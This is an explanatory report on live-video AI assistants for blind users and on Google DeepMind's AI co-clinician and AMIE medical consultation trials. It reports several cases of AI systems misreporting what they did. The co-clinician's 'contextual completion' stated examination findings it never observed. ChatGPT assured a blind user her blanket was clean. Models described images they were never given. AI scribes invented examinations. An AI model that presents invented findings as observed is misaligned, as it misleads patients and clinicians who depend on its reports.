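ChatGPT gained full-duplex voice models in July 2026, but video still ran on the older turn-based models at launch, so the silence continued (Thurrott, 2026). Other assistants can respond to what they see. For example, Google DeepMind's research prototype for blind users describes the scene as the camera moves, according to *Project Astra*.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Nine blind or low-vision people each did six navigation tasks and three object searches with three systems: Be My AI and two live video assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and the researchers' own VIA-Agent.

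| Result | Be My AI (photos) | Doubao | VIA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that matched the best route | 28.6% | 64.5% | 80.1% |
| Correct object identifications | 30.8% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Tasks completed in time | 13 of 81 | 65 of 81 | 72 of 81 |
| Median delay before a reply | 7.4 s | 2.3 s | 2.8 s |
| Delay exceeded by 5% of replies | 13.9 s | 7.6 s | 7.9 s |

VIA-Agent runs on a Doubao model instructed to keep the user's goal in mind, answer briefly and rate its confidence in each claim. It states confident claims plainly, hedges uncertain ones and leaves out the rest. In object identification, confident wrong statements fell from about 11% with Doubao to 3% with VIA-Agent. Participants also trusted VIA-Agent more, rating it 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for Doubao. One participant said she knew to double-check when it said it was unsure.

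The researchers tested their own design, VIA-Agent, on a small group. Participants completed more tasks with it than with Doubao, but the difference was not statistically significant. Directions also remain a weak point. Navigation with VIA-Agent took about five exchanges on average. If each direction has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Participants still completed 47 of the 54 navigation tasks, so they probably recovered from many wrong directions.

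Late replies are also still a danger. A person walking at one metre a second would cover at least 7.9 metres while waiting for any of the slowest 5% of VIA-Agent's replies, and more than 14 metres for the slowest 1%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues don't present VIA-Agent as a system for avoiding obstacles. They also didn't test whether it would abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it, so there is no evidence yet that sycophancy has lessened.

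Smart glasses leave both hands free and may help users aim the camera. In *VisAssist*, a collection of 13,413 videos filmed by visually impaired people, the footage is often blurred or oddly framed and often leaves out the information needed. A camera on glasses turns with the wearer's head, so directions can still be wrong if the head and body face different ways. CBS News' *AI-powered smart glasses offer independence for the visually impaired* describes a pair with distance sensors, which reduce the need to guess distance from a picture. In one study covered by the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), 13 blind or low-vision people each tried six scenarios with the LifeInsight system, and 63 of the 78 attempts succeeded.

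### Handing over to a sighted person

Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind woman they call Laura, who had spilled liquid on her bed and wanted to find the stain. She tried ChatGPT's live video first. It told her the blanket looked clean and she was "good to go". Several times, Laura moved the phone, pushed clothes aside and asked again, but ChatGPT never suggested a better angle.

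She then called a volunteer, who didn't see a stain at first either. The volunteer asked her to move the phone back, touch its camera and put her hand on the blanket directly below. Now both of them knew where Laura's hand was in the picture. The volunteer told her to move it to the right and said "right there" when the spot came into view. Laura scratched the fabric at that place, and the volunteer confirmed that it was the right spot.

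This is one search by one person, and Laura had already moved some of the clothes, which may have made the volunteer's job easier. But unlike ChatGPT, the volunteer changed the view and kept looking when she couldn't see the stain.

Using a human helper has drawbacks too. Be My Eyes is free and reports more than 10 million volunteers for over a million users (Be My Eyes, 2026), but the caller shows their home to a stranger. Callers can choose a friend or relative instead, if one is available. The helper also sees only what the camera shows. On Meta's smart glasses the camera is on the left side, and volunteers can't zoom in on the video, according to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*.

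Aira, which employs trained human interpreters, charges about $26 to $1,160 a month, according to Pratt Institute's *Assistive Technology* (2026). Aira's chief executive told Semafor that the company plans to lower prices as AI takes on some of the work (*How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible*, 2026). The company is keeping its few hundred human agents because some tasks, such as telling how many stairs are left, are still too hard for AI.

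Aira has combined people and AI in two ways. Aira says users of its photo chat can ask an interpreter to check an answer at no charge. In the trial of Google DeepMind's live prototype, interpreters supervised the calls for safety, according to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*. Supervision can catch a mistake that the user has no reason to suspect, but it takes up an interpreter's time even when the AI is right. It also reduces users' privacy, since Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* provide for sharing selected recordings with an AI company.

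Calling a person only when the assistant expresses uncertainty would require less human help. But VIA-Agent's hedged statements were right 81% of the time, so about four in five of those calls would confirm an answer that was already correct. Its confident statements were right 96% of the time, and no person would check the 4% that were wrong. ChatGPT did not hedge about the blanket, so this rule would not have brought in a volunteer. Laura called one because she knew she had spilled something.

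## AI co-clinician: a video examination tested against doctors

A patient on a video call seldom knows the medical meaning of what the camera shows or which question the doctor has left out, so an AI system that examines patients can make mistakes that the patient is unlikely to catch. Google DeepMind announced such a system, AI co-clinician, in April 2026 and described a trial of it in detail in May. In the trial, the system talked to people acting as patients, watched them through a webcam and guided them through physical examinations. Primary care physicians did better on the same cases, and the system sometimes reported examination findings that it had never elicited or observed.

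### A Talker and a Planner

The system builds on Gemini and Project Astra and divides the work between two agents. The Talker holds the conversation. The Clinical Planner tracks the patient's symptoms and maintains a list of goals, such as inspecting the eyes, that guide what the Talker does next. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) also describes the Planner as a safeguard that checks whether the Talker stays within safe clinical boundaries.

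In one session from the trial, an actor played a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which muscles tire abnormally fast.

1. The patient reported double vision. The Planner added a goal to inspect the eyes, and the Talker stopped asking questions and started looking.
2. The Planner kept an eye-movement test on the list for several turns while the Talker gave one direction of gaze at a time.
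3. The patient interrupted to ask about the disease. The Planner added a goal to explain it, and the Talker then returned to the examination.
4. The patient held out their arms, but only briefly. The weakness appears with sustained effort, so the Planner kept the goal active and the Talker asked for 30 seconds. This time the arms drifted.

This planning takes time. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* that this design had an average delay of 21.4 seconds per turn because its agents worked one after the other.

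### How the trial worked

The researchers used simulated consultations, in which trained people play patients from a script and an assessor scores the examiner against a checklist. They wrote 20 outpatient scenarios that depended on something the examiner had to see or hear. Ten internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) played the patients. The parts needed medical knowledge because the residents had to show some signs unprompted and others only if the examiner asked for the right test.

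The 120 consultations were split equally among four arms:

- AI co-clinician,
- the same system without its Planner,
- OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, in its August 2025 version, and
- three board-certified primary care physicians.

Each arm covered all 20 scenarios once and ten of them a second time with another actor. In every arm, the actors heard a voice and read a transcript but saw no face. They scored each consultation in two ways as soon as it ended.

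The first was a checklist specific to the case, with items worth 0, 1 or 2 points each. In one scenario, a construction worker complains of upper back pain but has a torn shoulder tendon. Five items cover the physical examination. One gives points for guiding him through the "empty can" test, in which he tries to raise an outstretched arm against resistance. Another item gives points for ruling out two red flags, a heart attack and a tear in the aorta. Red flags are symptoms or signs that call for urgent action or that the examiner must rule out.

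The second was TelePACES, a set of general ratings that the researchers adapted from an existing examination of clinical skills. The actors used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer the same questions for every case, such as how sensible the list of possible diagnoses was.

### The scores

| Case-specific checklist | Physicians | AI co-clinician | Without the Planner | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
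| Triage | 92% | 92% | 57% | 55% |
| History-taking | 93% | 80% | 37% | 48% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Communication and counselling | 92% | 75% | 32% | 35% |
| Treatment steps | 88% | 69% | 22% | 43% |
| Red flags | 87% | 67% | 18% | 20% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% | 9% | 18% |
| Total | 85% | 69% | 25% | 35% |

The system matched the physicians only in triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where). It trailed most in physical examination, by 22 percentage points, and in red flags, by 20. The researchers describe it as statistically non-inferior in communication, where it was 17 points behind. With 30 consultations in each arm, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two communicate equally well.

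Removing the Planner cut the total score from 69% to 25%, below GPT-Realtime's, even though the system still received continuous video and GPT-Realtime did not. Video helps little if the system never asks the patient to raise the weak arm. The actors noted that consultations without the Planner were shorter and that the system tended to leave the diagnostic work to an in-person doctor. However, Google DeepMind designed the Talker to work with a Planner, so a single agent designed to work alone might do better.

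GPT-Realtime can't take in continuous video, so the researchers let it request still frames during the conversation. Its 18% for physical examination partly reflects that workaround and its lack of any medical planning.

The comparison with the physicians may overstate their lead for two reasons. The actors did not know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician, and they may have scored fellow doctors more generously. The physicians also knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI, and doctors tend to perform better under observation than in daily practice.

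Other features of the trial probably made the task easier for everyone. The actors were doctors, so they could press on a particular spot when asked and describe the result precisely. Real patients may press in the wrong place or use a poor camera in a dark room. The scenarios also didn't include anyone whose symptoms had passed without any underlying disease, so the trial couldn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm about a healthy person.

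### What the system did well and badly

In the asthma scenario, the system asked the patient to demonstrate their inhaler. It noticed that they didn't shake the canister, that they held it several inches from their mouth and that they breathed in at the wrong moment, then coached them through the correct sequence. Spotting these three errors required the system to interpret movements correctly. The patient then showed relief, but they were played by an actor, so this isn't evidence that medicine reached the lungs. In the shoulder scenario, the system used the empty can test to trace the supposed back pain to the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder joint.

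The researchers reviewed 20 recordings of the system's consultations and found failures at every stage of an examination. The system left out tests that were possible over video, gave instructions that were too vague and drew conclusions without confirming them.

In a myasthenia consultation, the AI co-clinician told the patient to "follow my finger", although it has no finger. Doctors routinely give this instruction in person and could also use it on camera. The mistake is harmless because the patient notices it at once, and the system could have asked them to look left, right, up and down instead.

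In the pancreatitis scenario, the actor pointed to the area around the navel, but the system identified it as the upper abdomen, and this error affected its later questions. Upper abdominal pain is typical of pancreatitis, which may have biased the system toward that location. A patient would not notice the error unless the system named the location aloud and asked whether it was right.

The system failed to screen a depressed patient properly for self-harm. Such a conversation can sound normal to the patient, who may not know that a doctor should have asked about self-harm, or may be relieved that nobody did. Only someone who knows which questions are essential would notice the omission.

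Some of the errors that lost points were more dangerous than others. In a scenario about unstable angina, a warning sign of a heart attack, the system ended the conversation early and insisted that the patient go to an emergency room. It lost points because it wouldn't name needed tests such as an electrocardiogram. A patient who followed its advice would still have reached people who could do those tests, whereas a suicidal patient might have gone home without help.

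### Contextual completion

The researchers' most worrying discovery was a kind of fabrication they call "contextual completion", in which the system inferred an examination result from where the case seemed to be heading and reported it as if it had observed it. For example, it gave specific findings from listening to the body, which normally requires a stethoscope, when no such examination had taken place. In the pancreatitis scenario, it inferred rebound tenderness, which is pain when the examiner presses on the abdomen and then lets go, without asking the questions that would have confirmed it. The researchers say this happened "sometimes" but give no rate.

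A plausible diagnosis can hide the error. Suppose a patient's history makes a disease 50% likely, and a certain sign occurs in 80% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't. If a doctor tests for the sign and finds it, the probability of disease becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If the doctor tests for the sign and doesn't find it, the probability of disease falls to about 0.18. If an agent reports the sign only because it suspects the disease, the report adds no evidence and the probability is still 0.5, but anyone who trusts the report will put it at 0.89.

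In this example, half of the patients have the disease and 45% have the sign, so many of the agent's invented findings will happen to be true. Invented findings are even more likely to be true in a simulated consultation, because the script usually gives the patient the typical signs of one disease. An assessor who compares the agent's conclusions with the script may therefore find no error. To detect the fabrication, the assessor has to check whether the test took place.

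Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found a more extreme form of the same problem. When they asked leading models questions about images but left the images out, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asked to diagnose from missing scans, heart traces and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported normal results, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among its common answers. Correct answers hid the problem here too, as four models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding without seeing any images.

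The researchers describe contextual completion as a new risk, but doctors have seen something similar in AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recordings of consultations. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* reports that one note described a neurological examination that never happened. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* covers a trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen fabrications, including weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. Some also saw the notes drift towards particular diagnoses and their typical features.

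*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a check of 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes, which found fabrications in 1.47% of them. Of those fabrications, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment, which is about one serious fabrication per 155 sentences. If errors were independent, a 40-sentence note would have a 23% chance of containing at least one of these serious fabrications.

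A doctor who reads a scribe's note can spot an invented finding because they were at the consultation and know which examinations took place. When AI co-clinician runs the consultation alone, only the patient is there to notice, and they may not realise that the system could not have heard their lungs properly through a laptop. An invented finding can also affect the rest of a live consultation by leading the system to skip the test that would have contradicted it.

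The researchers recommend that such systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. They also suggest that future trials link every conclusion to a time in the recording. A reviewer who read "pain on release, observed at 6:42" could then watch that moment. Software could also reject any stethoscope finding from a call without a stethoscope. Labels alone would not be enough, because a model that invents a finding may also label it "observed".

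### Why general ratings missed failures

The system scored closer to the physicians on the general ratings than on the checklists. Its management plans scored 82% on the general ratings, compared with 90% for the physicians', but the gap grew from 8 points to 19 on the checklists, where the actors looked for particular treatment steps. The system was 11 points behind in listing possible diagnoses and about 20 points behind in red flags and physical examination, which none of the general questions specifically covered.

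An assessor who gives a general rating has to judge competence from an overall impression, and the system always made a good impression. The researchers noticed that the physicians spoke less fluently when they were less sure of a condition. The system stayed articulate and professional even when it omitted important questions, so an assessor could not tell from its manner that anything was missing.

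Earlier research on medical students had favoured general ratings over checklists as more reliable and valid, but the researchers argue that this may not hold for AI. They compared how two actors' scores for the same scenario ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime, using a measure that is 1 when the rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.92 for the total checklist score, but only 0.14 for how clearly the doctor explained things and −0.06 for how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns. The general rating of possible diagnoses reached 0.71, the same as the figures for red flags and physical examination, although it measured something different from the checklist.

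The general ratings did show one large failure. The system scored 39% for asking about past illnesses, while the physicians scored 93%. This rating question resembled a checklist item because it named a specific task.

Checklists also miss some errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors into written medical answers and had an AI model rescore them against detailed criteria. The score often stayed the same, in one example after a hundredfold error in a dose. The criteria worked best when they included a check of the fact in question. A checklist is therefore much less likely to catch an invented finding, which its author can't foresee, than a missing question about self-harm, which its author knows to include. In the AI co-clinician trial, the researchers identified contextual completion by reviewing recordings, not from the scores.

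The results also depend on who writes the checklist. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write checklists for AI-drafted medical notes. The researchers accepted a checklist only if it consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite, and 3,060 of 5,797 passed. Two clinicians' accepted checklists for the same case still often ranked the notes differently, partly because most of the later notes scored near the top. The checklist on which physicians scored 73% for physical examination may therefore include some tests that a competent doctor could reasonably skip.

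### The case for keeping a physician involved

Google DeepMind proposes "triadic care", in which an AI agent helps the patient and a physician keeps clinical authority over diagnosis and treatment. The researchers argue for this because the system, though it conversed well, was weakest at eliciting and observing signs and at ruling out dangers, and patients can't judge those things from the conversation. They suggest giving it repeatable measurements and summaries, and having it hand over to a physician promptly when uncertainty or risk is high. They are also wary of arrangements in which a person only monitors the system and steps in occasionally.

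Infobae's *Google dice que su IA asiste al médico* (2026), an opinion piece, takes the opposite view. It calls the "co-" in the name regulatory marketing and argues that the system already does about half of a primary care doctor's work. Its evidence is the announcement by Karthikesalingam and colleagues, which reports that the system equalled or exceeded physicians in 68 of 140 areas. But those 140 areas are the same seven checklist areas scored in each of 20 scenarios, not separate skills. Physicians scored higher in 72 of these comparisons, the system in 19, and they tied in 49. Each comparison rests on one or two consultations and sometimes on a single item worth two points, so ties are easy to get. More convincingly, the piece points out that Google and its academic partners designed the trial themselves.

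However, the trial doesn't show that triadic care works either, because no arm combined the system with a physician. How well it works would depend largely on what the physician sees. A physician who reads only the system's summary can't tell an invented finding from a real one, and may believe both. The tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it is called automation bias. A physician who watches the whole call could catch more mistakes but would save little time. As a compromise, the physician could repeat the most important parts of the examination, but would need to know which parts those are.

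Researchers could test this by giving physicians summaries with a few invented findings, giving only some of them access to the recording, and counting how many of the invented findings they catch. Google DeepMind states that the system is not intended for diagnosis, treatment or medical advice, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that it is unclear whether the system will become a product. According to Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Google has since tested a redesigned video system in a larger trial, and its AMIE system has also been used with real patients at a primary care clinic, in a study published in *The Lancet* in October.

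## AMIE on video: a faster design and a larger trial

With AI co-clinician's design, patients waited an average of 21.4 seconds for each reply. In August 2026 Google presented a redesigned system, a video version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which it first developed for text chat. The new system replies in 2.6 seconds and outscored physicians in a trial with 100 scenarios instead of 20. Its biggest lead was in physical examination, where AI co-clinician had trailed most. However, the physicians often didn't try to examine the patient, and AMIE found the right diagnosis almost as often by text as by video.

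### Three agents working in parallel

Careful reasoning takes time, but pauses in a conversation erode a patient's trust, as Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, explain. They write that a single agent can't yet reason carefully, watch the patient and reply at a natural speed. AMIE (Video) divides these jobs among three agents built on Google's Gemini models:

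- The Talker speaks with the patient. It starts a reply when it detects enough silence after the patient has spoken. To save time it reasons very little and looks only at the last 5 seconds of video, but it has the whole conversation so far and the latest notes from the other two agents.
- The Planner tracks the case and sets goals for the Talker, as it did in AI co-clinician. It updates its notes when the patient says something new, but at most once every 10 seconds.
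- The Perception agent reviews a longer stretch of video and sound and keeps a running list of medically relevant observations. If the patient coughs in the first minute, the cough stays on the list for the rest of the consultation.

AMIE's agents run at the same time, unlike AI co-clinician's, and the Talker replies using whatever notes are ready. When Nagda and colleagues compared the delays in simulated conversations, they ran the older design on a newer Gemini model, so the improvement comes mainly from the new arrangement. Over 20 replies, the patient would wait about 7 minutes in total with the older design and less than a minute with the new one.

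Digital Health Insights' *What happens when AI diagnostic tools start hearing and seeing patients?* (2026) describes an exchange that shows how the agents work together:

1. A patient reports pain in his neck and shoulder, and the Talker asks him to rotate his head.
2. He can turn it only part of the way, and his face shows discomfort. The Perception agent records both observations.
3. The Talker asks him to raise his arms. The system notices that he doesn't perform the movement as instructed because his range of motion is limited.
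4. The Planner takes these observations into account, and they support a diagnosis of muscle strain.

The patient's grimace would have left the Talker's 5-second window by the time he tried to raise his arms. It could still influence the diagnosis because the Perception agent had written it down.

### When the Talker relies on outdated notes

The design comes from a text-based sleep coach described in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024). The coach had two agents, a quick Talker and a slower Reasoner, that communicated through a shared memory. The Talker didn't have to wait for the Reasoner, but its information could be out of date because the Reasoner might not yet have processed the user's latest message.

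AMIE has the same weakness, and video makes it worse. If a patient winces and the Perception agent takes 9 seconds to add this to its list, the Talker can see the wince for the first 5 seconds and can read about it only after 9. If the Talker composes a reply between seconds 5 and 9, it has no information about the wince.

Spoken information can also arrive just after the Planner has started reasoning. Suppose the Planner is working on a sore shoulder when the patient mentions that his left hand has gone numb. The Talker receives this but does too little reasoning to work out what the numbness might mean. The Planner's next notes may not mention the hand, and the Talker may go on to the next shoulder test.

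Nagda and colleagues try to limit such problems in several ways. The Planner sets broad goals that seldom change, the instructions to the Talker cover cases where the notes don't match the conversation, and the system keeps processing new information while the Talker is speaking. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes another assistant with a fast and a slow part, argues that instructions alone can't cover every case. That assistant's software keeps an explicit record of the task's current state and checks each action against it, so an answer that took 10 seconds to prepare reaches the user only if it is still valid.

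Another remedy is to update the slower agent while it is still reasoning. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) tests this in Frogger, a video game in which the player must avoid collisions. A model that receives a new picture only after each move may step into danger that wasn't there when it started reasoning. If new pictures arrive during its reasoning, it can change its planned move. AMIE's Planner could use the same method to receive information about the numb hand while it is still reasoning.

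The Talker could also wait for the Planner before answering. Christakopoulou and colleagues let their Talker pause for the Reasoner when a request needed planning, such as one for a new coaching plan. A medical assistant could answer most remarks at once but wait before telling a patient that they don't need urgent care. An error in that advice could do far more harm than a pause of 10 or 20 seconds. The Talker would have to explain the pause, though, because AMIE's silences made some actors in the trial wonder whether the connection had failed.

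### The trial and its results

An outside organisation that prepares clinical examinations wrote the 100 scenarios, and 15 professional actors played the patients. The actors performed each scenario three times, once with AMIE on video, once with AMIE by text chat and once with one of ten primary care physicians on video. After each consultation, AMIE or the physician filled in a questionnaire about the likely diagnoses and the treatment.

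Twenty other physicians, with an average of about 15 years in practice, judged the recordings and questionnaires. The same physician scored all three versions of each scenario against a 20-point checklist. Some scenarios involved patients whose symptoms had passed and who had no disease, a group missing from the AI co-clinician trial.

| Result reported by Nagda and colleagues | AMIE (video) | AMIE (text) | Physicians (video) |
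|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Total checklist score | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 91% | 90% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 97% | 90% |

AMIE on video did significantly better than the physicians in every row except the last. The consultations took about the same time, 8.9 minutes for AMIE and 9.3 for the physicians.

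The diagnoses in the table come from the questionnaires. AMIE had more time for these than for its replies to the patient, so it could write several drafts and combine them. The 91% therefore reflects the quality of a report AMIE could send to a doctor after the call, and its advice during the call may have been less accurate. The physicians also answered after the call, but AMIE had the extra advantage of being free of its live time limits.

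According to the judges, AMIE and the physicians each avoided making things up in 93% of consultations. This doesn't rule out contextual completion (inventing examination findings, as AI co-clinician did) in AMIE, because a judge who gives one yes-or-no answer for a whole consultation can easily overlook an invented finding.

The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. The physicians scored higher than AMIE for building rapport (82% against 81%), building a partnership (74% against 66%) and showing interest in the patient as a person (77% against 67%), although none of these differences was significant. These results don't support Palepu and Schaekermann's statement that the actors also rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the physicians.

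### Why physicians trailed on examination this time

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) reported that physicians in the AI co-clinician trial scored 73% on physical examination and the AI scored 51%. In the new trial, the physicians scored 47% on perception and examination and AMIE scored 74%. Google had improved the system a great deal by adding the Perception agent, moving to newer models and focusing on getting the system to examine patients without prompting. But a better AI can't explain why the physicians' score fell by 26 points, slightly more than the AI's 23-point rise.

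The physicians had to keep their cameras off so that their appearance would not influence the actors. They could see the patient but couldn't demonstrate a movement, which is often the easiest way to explain it. This may have lowered their scores, especially for rapport. But it doesn't explain the fall from the earlier trial, because the patients couldn't see the physicians' faces then either.

A more important reason for the physicians' low score is that they often asked questions instead of asking the patient to move. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following their habits from the clinic, where they would examine the patient by hand. The text version of AMIE provides good evidence that attempting an examination mattered more than seeing the patient well. It had no camera but could still ask a patient to lift an arm and describe what happened. The judges gave it 51%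 for guiding patients through a physical examination, compared with 39% for the physicians.

Skipping an examination is sometimes justified. The earlier scenarios all depended on something visible or audible, so a good physician had a strong reason to check for it. The new scenarios covered a wider range of complaints, and in some, a physician could reasonably have felt sure of the diagnosis from the patient's answers alone. Nobody knows yet how often AMIE's extra tests would change a patient's treatment, or whether they would be worth the patient's effort.

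The checklists may also favour AMIE's way of working. In a scenario about gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, the four points for perception and examination went to someone who

- observed where the patient pointed,
- assessed any visible discomfort,
- checked for general signs such as tiredness and pallor, and
- noted that the patient was not in severe distress.

A physician can do most of this silently in a few seconds, but the judge has to find evidence of it in the recording or in the questionnaire, where physicians could answer "N/A" to questions about visual and audible cues. AMIE's Perception agent writes down such observations automatically, so part of AMIE's lead may come from better record-keeping, which is useful to the next doctor, rather than from a better examination.

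The physicians were different too. The three in the earlier trial came from teaching hospitals and knew they were being compared with AI. The ten in the new trial had one to nine years of experience after their training. Independent judges scored the new trial, while the actors had scored the earlier one. To test whether the physicians' scores reflected ability or habit, researchers could ask the same ten to repeat some scenarios with an explicit instruction to examine the patient. If their score rose to about 74%, a short reminder would achieve as much as the AI did.

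AMIE's 74% score is also limited because it mostly covers signs that a healthy adult can act. Actors can limp, wince or hold an arm still, but they can't produce jaundice or a swollen joint. The researchers left out skin diseases for this reason, and they also excluded children and intimate examinations.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and authors who work there may own its shares. Google has kept the code and the recordings private, so outsiders can't rescore the consultations. The study used outside scenario writers and judges, which reduces the risk of bias, but the judges could hear AMIE's synthetic voice, so they would often have known which consultations were the AI's.

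### Why video hardly changed the diagnosis

AMIE's score for perception and examination was 33 points higher by video than by text, but its first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases by video and 90% by text. Doctors can often ask about a sign they can't see, and Nagda and colleagues point to older research in which the patient's history alone led to the right diagnosis in the great majority of outpatient visits.

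The gastritis scenario shows how much a patient can convey in words. The patient first describes a dull ache in her upper stomach that gets worse after meals. If asked, she says she has been taking ibuprofen almost every day for two weeks, a common cause of gastritis. She also points to the sore place, but the gesture adds little to what a text chat would contain, because the script has her say that the ache is "right in the middle".

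The effect of a visible sign on the order of two diagnoses depends on how far apart they were beforehand:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a sign is with one disease as with another. If the history makes gastritis nine times as likely as an ulcer, a sign would put the ulcer first only if it were more than nine times as common with an ulcer as with gastritis. Few signs visible on camera are that decisive. But if the history leaves two diagnoses at 55% and 45%, a sign 1.3 times as common with the second is enough to reverse their order.

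Since the text version was already right in 90% of cases, video also had little room to improve the result. A smaller pilot with 20 other scenarios showed a similar pattern. An AI model scored the physicians' reasoning and diagnosis at 75% by text, 80% by voice and 76% by video, so seeing the patient didn't clearly help them either. AMIE scored 92.5% by text, 90% by voice and 97.5% by video, but these differences may be due to chance because each figure comes from only 20 consultations.

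Video should matter more when the patient's words are incomplete or wrong. A patient may name one medicine while holding up the bottle of another. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone with a flare-up of chronic lung disease who never types that they are critically short of breath. Their labored breathing would be visible on video. Patients may also be unaware of a sign such as a drooping eyelid, or not know how to describe it.

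The trial's scenarios could not measure this advantage well because the researchers hadn't designed them to require more than text. A better test would use pairs of scenarios in which the patient says exactly the same things but shows different signs, like the matched moments Chen used for cooking videos. A text system could not tell the two patients apart, so the difference between the text and video scores would show how much the camera contributes.

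Video may still be worth having when it doesn't change the diagnosis. The actors rated it 88% for ease and convenience, compared with 71% for text, and felt better understood. They found it much easier to show a painful movement than to describe one. For sensitive subjects, though, some preferred text because nobody nearby could overhear.

### What each agent adds, and what they all miss

Nagda and colleagues also tested AMIE's parts separately on 500 short scenes. Team members acted out 217 of them, and the other 283 used online videos of real patients, so the test could include signs that actors can't fake. AMIE had to respond at a chosen moment, and a Gemini model scored the response.

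The full system scored 59%, compared with 42% for the Talker alone. Adding only the Perception agent to the Talker raised the score to 58%, so that agent provided nearly all of the improvement. It helped most when the answer depended on a close look. The score rose from 33% to 88% on visible changes to the abdomen, such as swelling, and from 56% to 91% on eyelid problems.

The Planner added only one point overall because a single reply leaves little to plan. It made a clear difference in whole conversations, where the full system scored 87% across the 20 scenarios from the earlier trial and the Talker alone scored 71%. The 87% is not directly comparable with the 85% that physicians scored on the same scenarios, because the "patient" in these conversations was another AI model that supplied the visual signs as written captions. AMIE didn't have to recognise anything in a picture.

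Scores for individual signs in the short scenes varied widely. AMIE scored 88% on pain behaviour and 70% on muscles and joints, but 29% on a patient's emotional state, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary, often rapid eye movement. These gaps are serious because a tremor can be a sign of Parkinson's disease, and the pattern of nystagmus helps doctors tell an inner-ear problem from a stroke in a dizzy patient.

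A low image rate is a likely reason for the failures with fast movements. To capture a movement that repeats f times a second, a system needs an image rate r of

r > 2f

The resting tremor of Parkinson's disease is usually four to six shakes a second, so the system would need more than 12 images a second to follow all of it. Google's public interface for live Gemini models accepts at most one image a second. At that rate, a hand that shakes exactly five times a second is in the same position in every image and appears still. If AMIE receives images at a similar rate, a better model would not fix this, because the movement isn't in the data. Asking the patient to draw a spiral might help, since a tremor leaves a wavy line that a single image can show.

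The researchers warn that the automatic scores may not match physicians' judgments. The scores are more reliable for comparing versions of AMIE than for estimating how often it would recognise a sign in a real patient. Still, with a score of 3%, AMIE almost certainly can't assess nystagmus, and a safe system would tell the patient that it can't.

### The wrong knee

In one consultation, AMIE asked the patient to move their right knee, but the patient moved the left one. A judge noticed that AMIE didn't comment on this.

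AMIE could not have corrected the patient during the movement because it is turn-based, and a patient concentrating on bending a knee usually says nothing that would prompt a reply. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE can't interrupt when it sees a patient move incorrectly.

This doesn't explain why AMIE said nothing afterwards. The Talker could have asked for the other knee when the patient next spoke. By then its 5-second window may have shown only a patient sitting still, so it would have depended on the Perception agent's notes. The Perception agent may have confused left and right, which is easy on video because some cameras show a mirror image. Or it may have recorded the correct side, and the Talker didn't act on it. We can't tell from the judge's comment which of these happened.

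If the left knee bends normally and the system records this as a finding about the right knee, the doctor who reads its notes may rule out an injury to a knee that nobody has examined. The patient could prevent this if the Talker said, "I saw you bend your left knee. Is that the painful one?" This check would take a few seconds and wouldn't require the system to interrupt.

It would not be enough for movements that can cause harm, because a patient who loses their balance during a standing test needs a warning at once. A full-duplex system could give one, but only if it recognised the danger in time, which the models tested on cooking videos often failed to do. Until then, a turn-based assistant should ask the patient to hold on to something or have another person nearby before the test begins.

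### Noticing a problem without acting on it

AMIE sometimes detected a problem but didn't act on it. In the component tests, for example, it detected poor sound but didn't ask the patient to fix it.

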